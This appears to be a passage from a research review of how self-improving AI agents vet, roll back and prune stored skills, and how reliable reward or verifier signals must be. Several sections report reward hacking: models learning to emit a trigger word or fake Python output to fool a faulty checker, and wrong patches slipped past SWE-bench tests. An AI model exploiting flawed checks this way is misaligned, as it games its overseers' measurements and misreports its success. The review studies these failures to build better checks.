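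Random removal can also reveal harm from skills the agent never opened. In *The Regression Tax*, Tank and Nama (2026) studied 81 cases in which an agent answered a question about financial documents correctly without a skill library but wrongly with one. In 14 of them, the agent opened no skill, but the short skill descriptions in its prompt seemed to change its behaviour. A system that attributes failures only to skills the agent opened would miss all 14.

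### Storing a skill on trial

SkillForge stores each new skill as "trial". The skill becomes "active" after a set number of uses, and "stable" if its fitness reaches 0.7 after further use. A stable skill becomes active again if its fitness drops too far, and the system retires an active skill if its fitness falls below an even lower limit.

Promotion from trial to active depends only on the number of uses, so a skill that failed every time would still be promoted. SkillForge can't retire a skill during the trial, even though the agent is already using it in ordinary tasks, where it can do harm.

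SkillForge trains the language model while the library changes, and the verdicts come from the training environment's reward. Ge and colleagues collected records of 318 retirements. The retired skills' fitness had peaked at 0.67 on average and fallen by 0.28 by retirement, and 57.2% of the skills had once been stable. They conclude that advice that helps a weak model can hold back a better one. If so, a verdict that was correct when the skill was stored can become wrong later. But part of the decline could be an artefact, because the peak of a noisy success rate tends to be too high. Harder tasks or other skills can also lower a skill's fitness.

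A rule based on results can't judge a skill that the agent never uses. *Reflect After Failure* (2026) describes a system that suspends a skill if fewer than 90% of its uses run properly. Among uses where the skill ran and passed its other checks, the system also looks at how often the final answer was right, and with enough evidence it suspends the skill if that rate is below 60%. Under both rules, a skill that the agent doesn't call keeps its status.

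### Undoing a change

PSN sometimes reorganises its library after a success, for example by merging two duplicate skills. It then tests the new version on three recent tasks that involve the affected skills and restores the old version if the success rate drops by more than 20%.

With only three tasks, losing even one success is a drop of at least a third, so the rule effectively allows no net loss. If all three tasks succeeded before and each has a 90% chance of succeeding after a harmless change, PSN will undo that change 27% of the time. If a bad change cuts the chance to 70%, PSN will keep the change 34% of the time.

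This rollback rule applies only to reorganisation. PSN adds a new skill to the library before running it and relies on later repairs to fix any faults. It also edits skills with good records less often. Under Shi and colleagues' formula, the chance that a skill is edited falls from 96% at a reliability score of 0 to 21% at a score of 1. PSN judges success from both game feedback and a critic, so it would also edit a faulty skill less often if the critic kept passing it.

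PSN made a diamond tool in all six runs with the component that finds and repairs faults, but in none of the three runs without it. The difference was small for iron tools, which took 22 rounds on average with the component and 25 without. Later repair seems to matter most for long chains of skills, although the same component also fixes new programs when they first fail.

### Testing changes on held-out tasks

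Some systems accept a change only after testing it on tasks that they didn't use to write it. *EvoSkill* (Alzubi, Provenzano and colleagues, 2026) describes one that keeps a short list of the best versions of an agent. A language model analyzes the agent's failures alongside the correct answers and proposes a new or revised skill. The system then scores the agent with that skill on a separate validation set. The new version joins the list if it beats the weakest version or if the list still has room, so early versions get in regardless of their score.

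On questions about US Treasury documents, EvoSkill raised accuracy from 60.6% to 65.8% in its best single run, and to 67.9% when Alzubi and colleagues merged skills from several runs. But the validation set had only 17 questions, so at around 60% accuracy a score has a standard error of 12 percentage points, which is larger than either improvement. A test this small can catch a skill that lowers accuracy drastically, but not one that lowers it by a few points.

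*SkillOpt* (2026) uses a stricter rule, accepting an edit only if the average validation score rises. *SAGE* (2026) points out that noise alone can raise the average, and that the average doesn't show which tasks the edit fixed or broke. SAGE instead compares results task by task and accepts an edit only if noise is unlikely to explain the improvement.

With GPT-5.5 running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, SkillOpt's skills raised scores on all five benchmarks tested, by 5 to 57.5 points. In the same comparison, EvoSkill's skills lowered the score on one benchmark by 20.4 points, so a held-out test doesn't guarantee that a skill will help.

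Improvements can also fail to carry over to new tasks. *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (Piao, Wang and Chen, 2026) examined 21 skills that had improved results on their training tasks. On test tasks, five kept the whole improvement, 13 kept part of it and three kept none. This supports testing on separate tasks, but *EvoSkill v2* (2026) found that choosing among successive versions by validation score would have done no better overall than using the last version.

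Validation also requires many extra runs for each change. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *EvoGuard*, found a way to do most of this work in advance. They first measured 1,137 rewrites of written skills, with each rewrite based on a single task, and 42.2% did worse than the version they replaced. Most of the losses were small, and some were probably noise, but 7.7% of the rewrites lowered the success rate by at least 10 points.

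Wang and colleagues then trained a small language model on such measurements to pick the better of two versions of a skill. On ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, two agents using this selector averaged 56.5% success, compared with 45.5% when they accepted every rewrite and 36.7% with no skills. Untrained language-model judges did no better than accepting everything. The selector compares only the texts, but its training required test tasks for every kind of task the agent would face. Each benchmark also had its own separately trained selector.

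### Counting what a skill breaks

To see whether a candidate skill does more good than harm, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillGen*, run the same tasks with and without it and calculate its net effect:

net effect = failures repaired − successes broken

SkillGen writes several versions of a skill and keeps the one with the largest net effect, unless that effect falls below a set minimum. The verdicts come from a task evaluator, which can be a benchmark score, a check of the environment or a language-model judge.

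The net effect divided by the number of tasks is the change in the success rate, so the net effect adds nothing to a comparison of averages. Separate counts of repaired and broken tasks are more informative. A skill that repairs 20 failures and breaks nothing has the same net effect as one that repairs 60 and breaks 40. But if a skill made no difference, chance would produce a split as uneven as 60 to 40 about 6% of the time, and one as uneven as 20 to 0 about twice in a million. SkillGen also uses the broken tasks to guide its next revision.

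Skill libraries often make an agent fail tasks that it completed without them. Across 18 comparisons between agents with and without skill libraries, Tank and Nama found that the libraries fixed 553 failures but broke 324 successes, which cancelled 59% of the gain. In one set of comparisons, a library that fixed 10 tasks and broke 2 did better than one that fixed 12 and broke 7. However, they ran each condition only once, so both totals include tasks whose result changed by luck.

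In Ma and colleagues' ablation, the full system beat a version without the acceptance rule on every combination of model and dataset they tried. They also found that repeated revision could make a skill worse. By the eighth round, the latest version of a skill scored an average of 3.1 points below using no skill, while the best version so far scored 8.1 points above it.

The second figure is probably too high, because the same tasks were used to choose the best version and to measure it. If eight useless versions were tested on 50 tasks, and the outcome changed at random on a fifth of them, the best version would appear to gain about nine points, assuming independent errors. The results on new tasks are better evidence. Average accuracy rose for all eight models, by 3.3 to 10.1 points. Of 80 comparisons, 50 improved, 25 stayed the same and five got worse, so a few harmful skills still got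 through.

### Pruning the library

Qiu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRefine*, describe a system that stores "patterns", which are written advice, code or small specialised agents. It regularly removes the lowest-scoring 20% and merges patterns that are nearly the same. Leaving out a small constant, each pattern's score is

(successes / uses) × log(1 + uses) × (1 + uses / retrievals)

The three factors favor patterns that lead to success, that the agent uses often, and that it tends to use when the system retrieves them. The task's feedback determines whether the agent succeeded, and a language model decides whether it used the pattern.

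Qiu and colleagues tested AutoRefine with and without this maintenance on 180 trip-planning tasks from a benchmark called TravelPlanner.

| | With maintenance | Without maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Plans that met every requirement | 35.6% | 31.1% |
| Plans that met all the user's explicit requirements | 38.9% | 44.4% |
| Patterns stored at the end | about 24 | 108 |
| Share of retrieved patterns that the agent used | 71% | 8% |

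Without maintenance, the agent at first used 68% of the patterns it retrieved, and the share fell as the library filled up. The effect on the plans is less certain, since the difference between 35.6% and 31.1% is only eight plans. The test removed pruning and merging at the same time, so it doesn't show which helped.

In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested deleting and merging lessons separately. Their agents repeatedly tried to improve a machine-learning program or graphics-processor code, and stored lessons along the way. Deleting any lesson that the agent hadn't chosen in five attempts raised scores by 4.1% on average, compared with 2.2% for merging similar lessons. This kind of deletion doesn't require judging success, but it removes only the lessons that the agent ignores. A faulty cupboard skill would stay in the library as long as the robot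 kept using it.

### What strict rules throw away

The TravelPlanner results also show a possible drawback of pruning. Plans met all the user's explicit requirements in 80 cases without maintenance, compared with 70 with it. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the larger library sometimes contained a pattern that suited a particular case.

AutoRefine's formula makes such patterns easy to lose. A pattern retrieved once and used once, successfully, scores about 1.4. A pattern used in 20 of 40 retrievals, with only eight successes, scores about 1.8. The system would remove the first pattern sooner, even though it has never failed. AutoRefine also removes a fifth of the library each time it prunes, however good the patterns are.

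Deleting unused lessons carries a similar risk. One of the models Tam and colleagues tested chose only 0.5 to 0.6 lessons per attempt, so it would use at most about three in five attempts. That may be enough for an agent that repeats one task and then starts a new library, but a household robot would lose skills it rarely needs, such as defrosting the freezer.

A check that allows no new failures can also reject good skills. *FINSKILLOPS* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about company filings. It accepts a skill only if the skill improves the target questions, breaks none in a protected set and doesn't activate where it shouldn't. If the protected set had 50 questions and the agent got each one right 98% of the time, a harmless skill would pass the protected-set check only 36% of the time.

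A skill with no average benefit may still be worth keeping for some tasks. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) reports one test in which a skill raised scores by 6.6 points on 53 mathematics problems but lowered them by 4.9 on the other 71, so the effects cancelled out. Restricting the skill to the first group, rather than deleting it, would keep the benefit. However, those 53 problems shared a recurring correct answer option, so the skill may have helped partly by exploiting that pattern.

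A skill's value can also change with the software around the model. In another test from the same paper, a short instruction about answer format added 66.2 points with the simplest software but only 2.2 with a later version that enforced the format itself. If the software changes again, a skill that seemed redundant may become useful, which is a reason to deactivate old skills rather than delete them.

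### Who judges the later results?

EvoSkill needs correct answers for its validation questions, SkillOpt needs a program that can check each result, and EvoGuard needs measured results to train its selector. These systems still need ground truth, but at a later stage than a gate that checks each skill before storing it. Checking later can take less work, because one set of labelled tasks can test many skills. However, an agent that invents its own tasks won't have such a set.

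SkillGen can use a language-model judge instead. Repeated use can average out the judge's random errors. If the judge is wrong 20% of the time in each direction, a skill that works 90% of the time will pass in 74% of its uses, and one that works 30% of the time will pass in 38%. After enough uses, the two are easy to tell apart. But if the judge always mistakes the weaker skill's particular kind of failure for success, that skill will pass 94% of the time and look better than the good one.

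## Does self-improvement require a reliable signal from the environment?

An agent that invents its own tasks has no answer key, so it has to improve on weaker evidence or not at all. The statement that self-improvement "requires" a reliable signal can mean any of these claims:

- An agent can't improve without some information from outside itself.
- An agent can't improve unless that information is perfectly reliable.
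- An agent can't keep improving unless the signal is accurate enough for the amount of search and reuse that depends on it.

The evidence contradicts the claim that self-improvement requires a perfect signal. It supports the view that agents need outside information to improve at most skills, though not for every kind of improvement. The claim that the signal must be accurate enough fits the results best, but it is not very informative until someone specifies how accurate is enough.

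### The argument for learning from outcomes

Reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that agents should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. A person who scores an action before seeing its consequences can reward only what that person already recognises as good. A reward taken from the world, such as a change in someone's heart rate during a fitness programme, doesn't have this limit. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system. TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* reports that it earned a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad after learning from "continual interaction with a formal proving system". In a later talk covered by Physics World, Silver said that giving an AI existing human knowledge doesn't explain how it can learn to solve problems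 for itself.

This is an argument for grounding, which is different from reliability. A heart-rate monitor measures something real, but its readings can be wrong, and even a correct reading can be a poor guide to fitness.

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati et al., 2024) makes a stricter argument. In its design, a language model proposes plans, and external checkers test each one and report any faults. Every plan that passes is guaranteed to be sound, however unreliable the model, but only if the checkers never pass a bad plan, which means a false-positive rate of zero. Improvement doesn't require that guarantee, since an agent can get better while still making mistakes.

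Early experiments on self-correction also favoured outside checks. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) found that models often did worse after reviewing their own reasoning without outside feedback. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks* (Stechly et al., 2024) found the same for GPT-4 on number puzzles, graph colouring and planning. GPT-4 did much better when a sound external checker replaced its own criticism.

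Those models are now old, and newer ones often check their work while solving a problem. But developers trained many of these newer models by reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, so the outside information may have come during training, and their self-checking doesn't refute the argument for outside checks. In Advani's telecom result, agents made few false claims when a simulated customer could also check the system, which is consistent with the argument but doesn't prove it.

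### What a model can learn from judging itself

Judging an answer can be easier than producing one, as it is with Sudoku. *Mind the Gap* (2024) calls this advantage the generation-verification gap and identifies two conditions for using it. The model's attempts must vary, or it has nothing to choose between, and its judgements must carry information about which attempts are better.

The gap is positive when the answers the judge chooses are right more often than the model's answers overall. By the precision formula, this happens exactly when *t*, the pass rate for successes, exceeds *f*, the pass rate for failures.

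A model can sometimes create such a gap by taking a majority vote among its own answers. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found one on three of its test datasets. Suppose a question has one tempting wrong answer and the model answers correctly 60% of the time. If its attempts are independent, a majority vote over five of them will be right 68% of the time. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers its accuracy to 32%.

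Training on the majority answer can work even when that answer is usually wrong. *Checking the Checkers*, the review of training with unreliable verdicts, describes a run in which only 37% of the majority answers were right at the start, but 92% of the rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers were scattered, so most didn't match the wrong majority answer and correctly received no reward. In the same study, one model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% without using the correct answers.

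Scores like these can mislead. When another study in the review gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards, the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The effect didn't carry over to other model families. One possible explanation is that the model had seen the problems before, since it could complete 54.6% of them word for word from the first part of the text. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but a higher score on an old benchmark is weak evidence that a self-generated reward contained useful information.

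### Where sharpening stops

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) studied rewards computed from a model's own outputs, such as agreement with its majority answer or confidence in its own words. They conclude that all these rewards "sharpen" the model, strengthening its initial preferences. For majority voting, they prove that the model ends up always giving the answer that was most common at the start, provided that answer stays the most common and each update makes it more likely.

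In the idealised version, each step multiplies the odds of the leading answer by a constant. Suppose a model starts by giving a particular wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time and various other answers the rest of the time. If each step doubles the odds, after five steps the model gives the wrong answer 96% of the time and the right one 3% of the time. If the right answer had started at 40%, it would have reached 96% instead.

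The ceiling is therefore the share of problems on which the most common answer is already right. In one study from the review, the most common answer was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 problems and 73% of AIME 2024 problems, which would put that model's ceilings at 74% and 27%.

These ceilings apply strictly only if learning on one problem doesn't affect the others. He and colleagues trained a small model on six problems, one at a time, where the answer with the highest reward was mostly wrong. The model still learned to solve two problems it wasn't trained on. On the training problems themselves, its main answer rarely changed between right and wrong. It did so on only three of 25 problems trained separately.

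Training on majority votes at first matched or beat training on the true answers, but with longer training, accuracy fell while the model's self-generated reward kept rising. He and colleagues tried five such rewards, tuning the settings of each, and nearly every run eventually got worse. The most stable settings lasted about 1,000 steps. One reward was the probability of the whole answer, which shrinks as the answer gets longer because it is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so the model learned to write very short answers. Two others averaged the model's certainty over the text, and the model learned to repeat itself.

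An agent can improve for a while without new outside information by doing more consistently what it already does right most of the time. This could make an unreliable grasping routine more dependable, but a robot can't learn this way whether an unfamiliar cupboard door slides or swings. Most new skills depend on facts like this about the world, which the agent has to observe.

### Does the signal have to be perfect?

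Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a language model on answers that a program or another model marks right or wrong. In a common version, the language model attempts each problem several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens when the marks contain random errors. A right answer earns an average reward of *t* and a wrong one earns *f*, so right answers tend to beat the average whenever *t* exceeds *f*. If *b* is the probability that the model answers wrongly, it changes at a rate proportional to

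−(*t* − *f*) × *b*²(1 − *b*)² / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. When *t* exceeds *f*, wrong answers gradually disappear. When the two are equal, training has no overall direction, and when *f* is larger, the model gets worse. Errors slow learning in this theory but don't change where it ends.

The formula also implies that training can't create a solution the model never produces, though it can make a rare one common. If the model never solves a problem, *b* is 1 and the rate of change is zero.

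Rad and colleagues tested the theory by adding random errors while training a small model to write Python, and the results changed direction where the theory predicts. But training runs are finite, so slower learning still lowers the final score. With *t* − *f* at 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were missed successes and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

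In another experiment from the review, reversing the rewards for 40% of questions lowered a Qwen model's final score on MATH-500 only from 76% to 72%. Reversing the rewards for half of the questions made *t* and *f* equal and prevented learning. A Llama model collapsed when only 30% were reversed, which the theory doesn't predict.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that real checkers make consistent mistakes, not random ones, and that some of the "wrong" labels in earlier work were right. Its experiments with the model's typical mistakes found a clear loss of accuracy. This weakens the claim that noise is harmless, but doesn't show that the signal must be perfect.

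JURY-RL is a more realistic example of learning from an imperfect signal. The system translates the model's majority answer into a formal statement and tries to prove it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Because the translation can go wrong, only 84.5% of the answers it accepts are right. Yet training with this check worked about as well as training with the true answers. For one model, the average score on nine benchmarks was 35.40 with the check and 35.56 with the true answers.

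### Errors that training can find

A model can't exploit random errors, because no behaviour makes them more likely. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studied errors that a model can learn to trigger. The models learned to add and subtract decimals, and an exact checker marked their answers. The researchers then built specific mistakes into the checker.

In one version, any answer containing the word "Certainly" passed. The model learned to begin with that word and mostly kept doing the arithmetic, but its accuracy stopped rising at about 64%, compared with 86% when the checker was correct. In another version, the word was "python". The model began writing what looked like Python code, followed by made-up output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%.

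Checking that *t* exceeded *f* before training would not have revealed the problem. Both versions passed every right answer, so *t* was 1, and *f* starts close to 0 when the trigger is rare. Training then raised *f* by making the trigger common. According to Egashira and colleagues, total collapse can follow even from a very low starting rate. A better guide was how often the model used the trigger at the start, multiplied by how much using it raised the reward.

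False rejections did much less harm. When the checker rejected right answers in a certain format, the model learned to avoid that format and eventually did about as well as with a correct checker. The model also didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

A signal therefore doesn't have to be perfect, but, as with the robot classifiers, its accuracy before training doesn't show that it is safe.

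### Why a library needs more than *t* above *f*

Even if the error rates stay constant, the condition for learning from noisy rewards isn't enough for a skill library. Training can succeed when *t* is only slightly above *f* because it averages over thousands of attempts, so later verdicts can outweigh a wrong one. A gate usually judges each skill only once, and any failed skill it accepts stays in the library.

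The critic in OpenSkill, the system from Yan and colleagues, passed 80% of working skills and 58% of failed ones. A gate using such a critic would need about 45 independent verdicts on every skill to classify 95% of each kind correctly. If the critic always reaches the same verdict on the same skill, extra verdicts do not improve accuracy.

A policy that improves with training also produces fewer failures for the detector to misjudge, whereas reusing a failed skill from a library produces more.

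The table compares three critics from earlier sections. The last column shows the result of applying their error rates to the simple model of a growing library, where each new skill depends on two older ones, with a library that starts without errors. Differences and ratios are based on unrounded values.

| Critic | *t* | *f* | *t* − *f* | *f*/*t* | Eventual purity in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
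| Universal Verifier | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.12 | 96% |
| GPT-4o critic on WebArena | 0.89 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 79% |
| OpenSkill's critic | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0% |

All three critics meet the condition for learning. The GPT-4o critic has a slightly higher *t* − *f* than the Universal Verifier, but it produces a much less pure library, and its false-positive rate is only just below the threshold at which purity collapses. Both the comparison and the library model are rough, so the change in ranking matters more than the exact percentages. A developer who chose a critic by *t* − *f* could choose the wrong one for gating a skill library.

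### When the environment's signal is wrong

Tests and sensors can also be wrong, even where studies treat them as ground truth. The tests supplied with MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, passed 15.3% of the programs that more thorough tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of those programs were actually wrong, so the true rate is probably closer to 8%.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined how such gaps affect training. According to the review, the gaps inflated the training reward by about eight points but had almost no effect on accuracy on new problems. The number of false passes didn't grow over 800 steps, so the model apparently never learned to exploit them.

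In a study of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software, an attacker tried to get a patch known to be wrong past the tests. It succeeded on 18.4% of the sampled tasks with one attempt and on 28.5% with repeated attempts. When a language model was used to write better tests, 61.9% of its new tests were defective and rejected the correct patch.

Simulated robot tasks have faulty checks too. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited the success checkers for 142 simulated robot tasks. One language model compared each task's instructions with the checker's code, predicted situations where the two would disagree and built them in the simulator. A second model then judged each scene from images, without seeing the code. The audit found 61 defects in 49 tasks, and two people confirmed every defect.

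Forty of the defects made checkers accept failures. One checker accepted a computer mouse as placed on a stand while the gripper still held it 21 centimetres above, because it checked for the command to open the gripper instead of whether the fingers had let go. Another accepted a stack of blocks that was already falling over. The other 21 defects made checkers reject successes, such as a stapler placed correctly on a mat but turned by 5 degrees.

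Song and colleagues repaired the checkers and scored the same robot runs again. At most 9.1% of any policy's verdicts changed, and the rankings stayed the same. But the errors were concentrated in a few tasks, which is a worse problem for a skill library than the averages suggest. On a task that required pressing a bell, one policy's success rate fell from 95% to 20%. Another policy lost all its successes because its gripper had always stopped above the bell. A gate using the original checker would have stored the second policy's skill as a success, and running it again would have repeated the error.

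The repairs suggest how to build a better environment signal. The new checkers measure physical contact instead of commands, test only what the instruction asks for, and pass an attempt only if the result lasts for one second.

Real robots have less information. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* simulated a success flag that uses only data from the robot's joints. The study varied the objects' position and friction to make some attempts fail, then kept 500 attempts at each of two tasks, all of which the flag had marked as successes. Of these flagged successes, 47.6% were false when the task was to pass a cube from one arm to the other, and 31.8% were false when it was to insert a peg. These rates depend on the disturbances used, so they don't estimate how often real robots report false successes.

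The study also trained two detectors to find the false successes. The table gives the results for the peg task, and its last column shows the detectors' error rates applied to all 500 attempts.

| Check after the flag | False successes caught | Real successes kept | Share of remaining attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 68% |
| Joint movements | 65% | 81% | 83% |
| Camera image | 94% | 99% | 97% |

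The camera helped because it added information about the peg, which joint movements reflect only indirectly. Even the result for joint movements would be worse on a real robot, where sensor noise would hide the tiny differences it relied on. Adding a second kind of evidence may therefore help a gate more than applying a better rule to the same evidence.

### What an exact checker guarantees

Lean's proof checker provides about as reliable a signal as possible. If its core program has no bugs, it accepts no invalid proofs, so *f* is zero and an agent can retry any number of times without risking a false pass.

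In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). No person could have checked a proof of that length line by line, so the case shows how much an exact checker can help people trust the result of a very large search. It doesn't show that such a search needs an exact checker to succeed, because the certification doesn't reveal how much the search relied on Lean's checks.

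The guarantee also covers only the formal statement. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five collections of Lean problems and reported 4,833 findings. A computer could confirm 398 of them, such as statements that have counterexamples or theorems that are true only because their assumptions contradict each other. Some faults raised the scores of theorem-proving systems and others lowered them.

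A formal specification that fails to capture the goal is less likely to go unnoticed for a famous conjecture, whose statement is short enough for many experts to inspect. An agent that writes its own specifications doesn't have that protection. Suppose it has to write a function that sorts a list, and its specification requires only that the output be in order. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies that specification, so an exact checker will accept it. To rule this out, the specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

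Many skills have no complete specification to check against. A robot can't prove that a cupboard is tidy, and a web agent can't prove that a customer will be satisfied. An exact checker can still cover part of such a task, for example by confirming that a program never deletes a file, while a less reliable detector judges the rest.

### Spending a little ground truth

An agent may be able to get ground truth for some of its attempts, for example by asking a person or running a resource-intensive test. *When Self-Belief Misleads* tested this in mathematics training, with true answers available for only 20% of the problems. Its method, CARE, trains two small classifiers to predict which majority answers are wrong and which of those would mislead training most. It obtains the true answers for these problems, keeps the majority answers predicted to be reliable, and discards the rest. The table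 shows average scores on six benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen3 model.

| True answers used | 1.7B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20%, chosen at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20%, chosen by CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Randomly chosen labels made almost no difference, while CARE closed most of the gap to full supervision for the largest and smallest models. Part of the gain came from discarding unreliable answers. Even the randomly chosen labels worked better when the model trained on them alone, without the majority answers for the other 80%.

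CARE's measure gives the highest value to problems where the right answer appears among the model's attempts but loses the vote, so CARE doesn't simply check the answers that the model rates highest. The active queries used with robots, by contrast, checked the highest-rated cases, where a false positive does the most harm. A gate has a similar reason to check the skills that its detector passes, since a failed skill that the detector rejects never enters the library.

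In the earlier example, 20 of the 100 candidate skills work, and the lenient detector passes 19 of those along with 28 that fail. Checking every skill that passed would produce a library of 19 working skills and no failures, and would require 47 checks instead of 100.

Suppose the agent can run only ten checks, on skills chosen at random from those that passed the detector. If it stores only the skills that these checks confirm, it gets about four working skills. If it also stores the 37 unchecked skills, the library will contain about 41 skills, of which only 46% work. A few ground-truth checks therefore protect the library well only if the agent keeps unchecked skills out or treats them as provisional.

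Checking the ten highest-rated skills instead of a random ten also tests the detector. If skills with higher scores are more likely to work, each of the top ten should have at least a 40% chance of working. At exactly 40%, all ten would fail only 0.6% of the time, so ten failures would be strong evidence that the search had found skills the detector wrongly rates highly.

Whether to check a detector's passes or its rejections depends on which mistakes it makes. Programs that compare mathematical answers with a key rarely pass a wrong answer but often reject right ones written in an unexpected form. In one audit covered by the review, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. It makes more sense to check these programs' rejections. Language-model critics more often pass failures, so their passes need more attention.

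Occasional ground truth may also fail to stop exploitation during training. Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty checker with the exact one at regular intervals. Using the exact checker on every tenth step turned a plateau into a delay, but preventing collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the model kept producing the trigger. CoEvoSkills has an advantage because it runs hidden tests on every skill that its critic passes, so each false pass leads to stronger tests instead of a faulty skill being stored.
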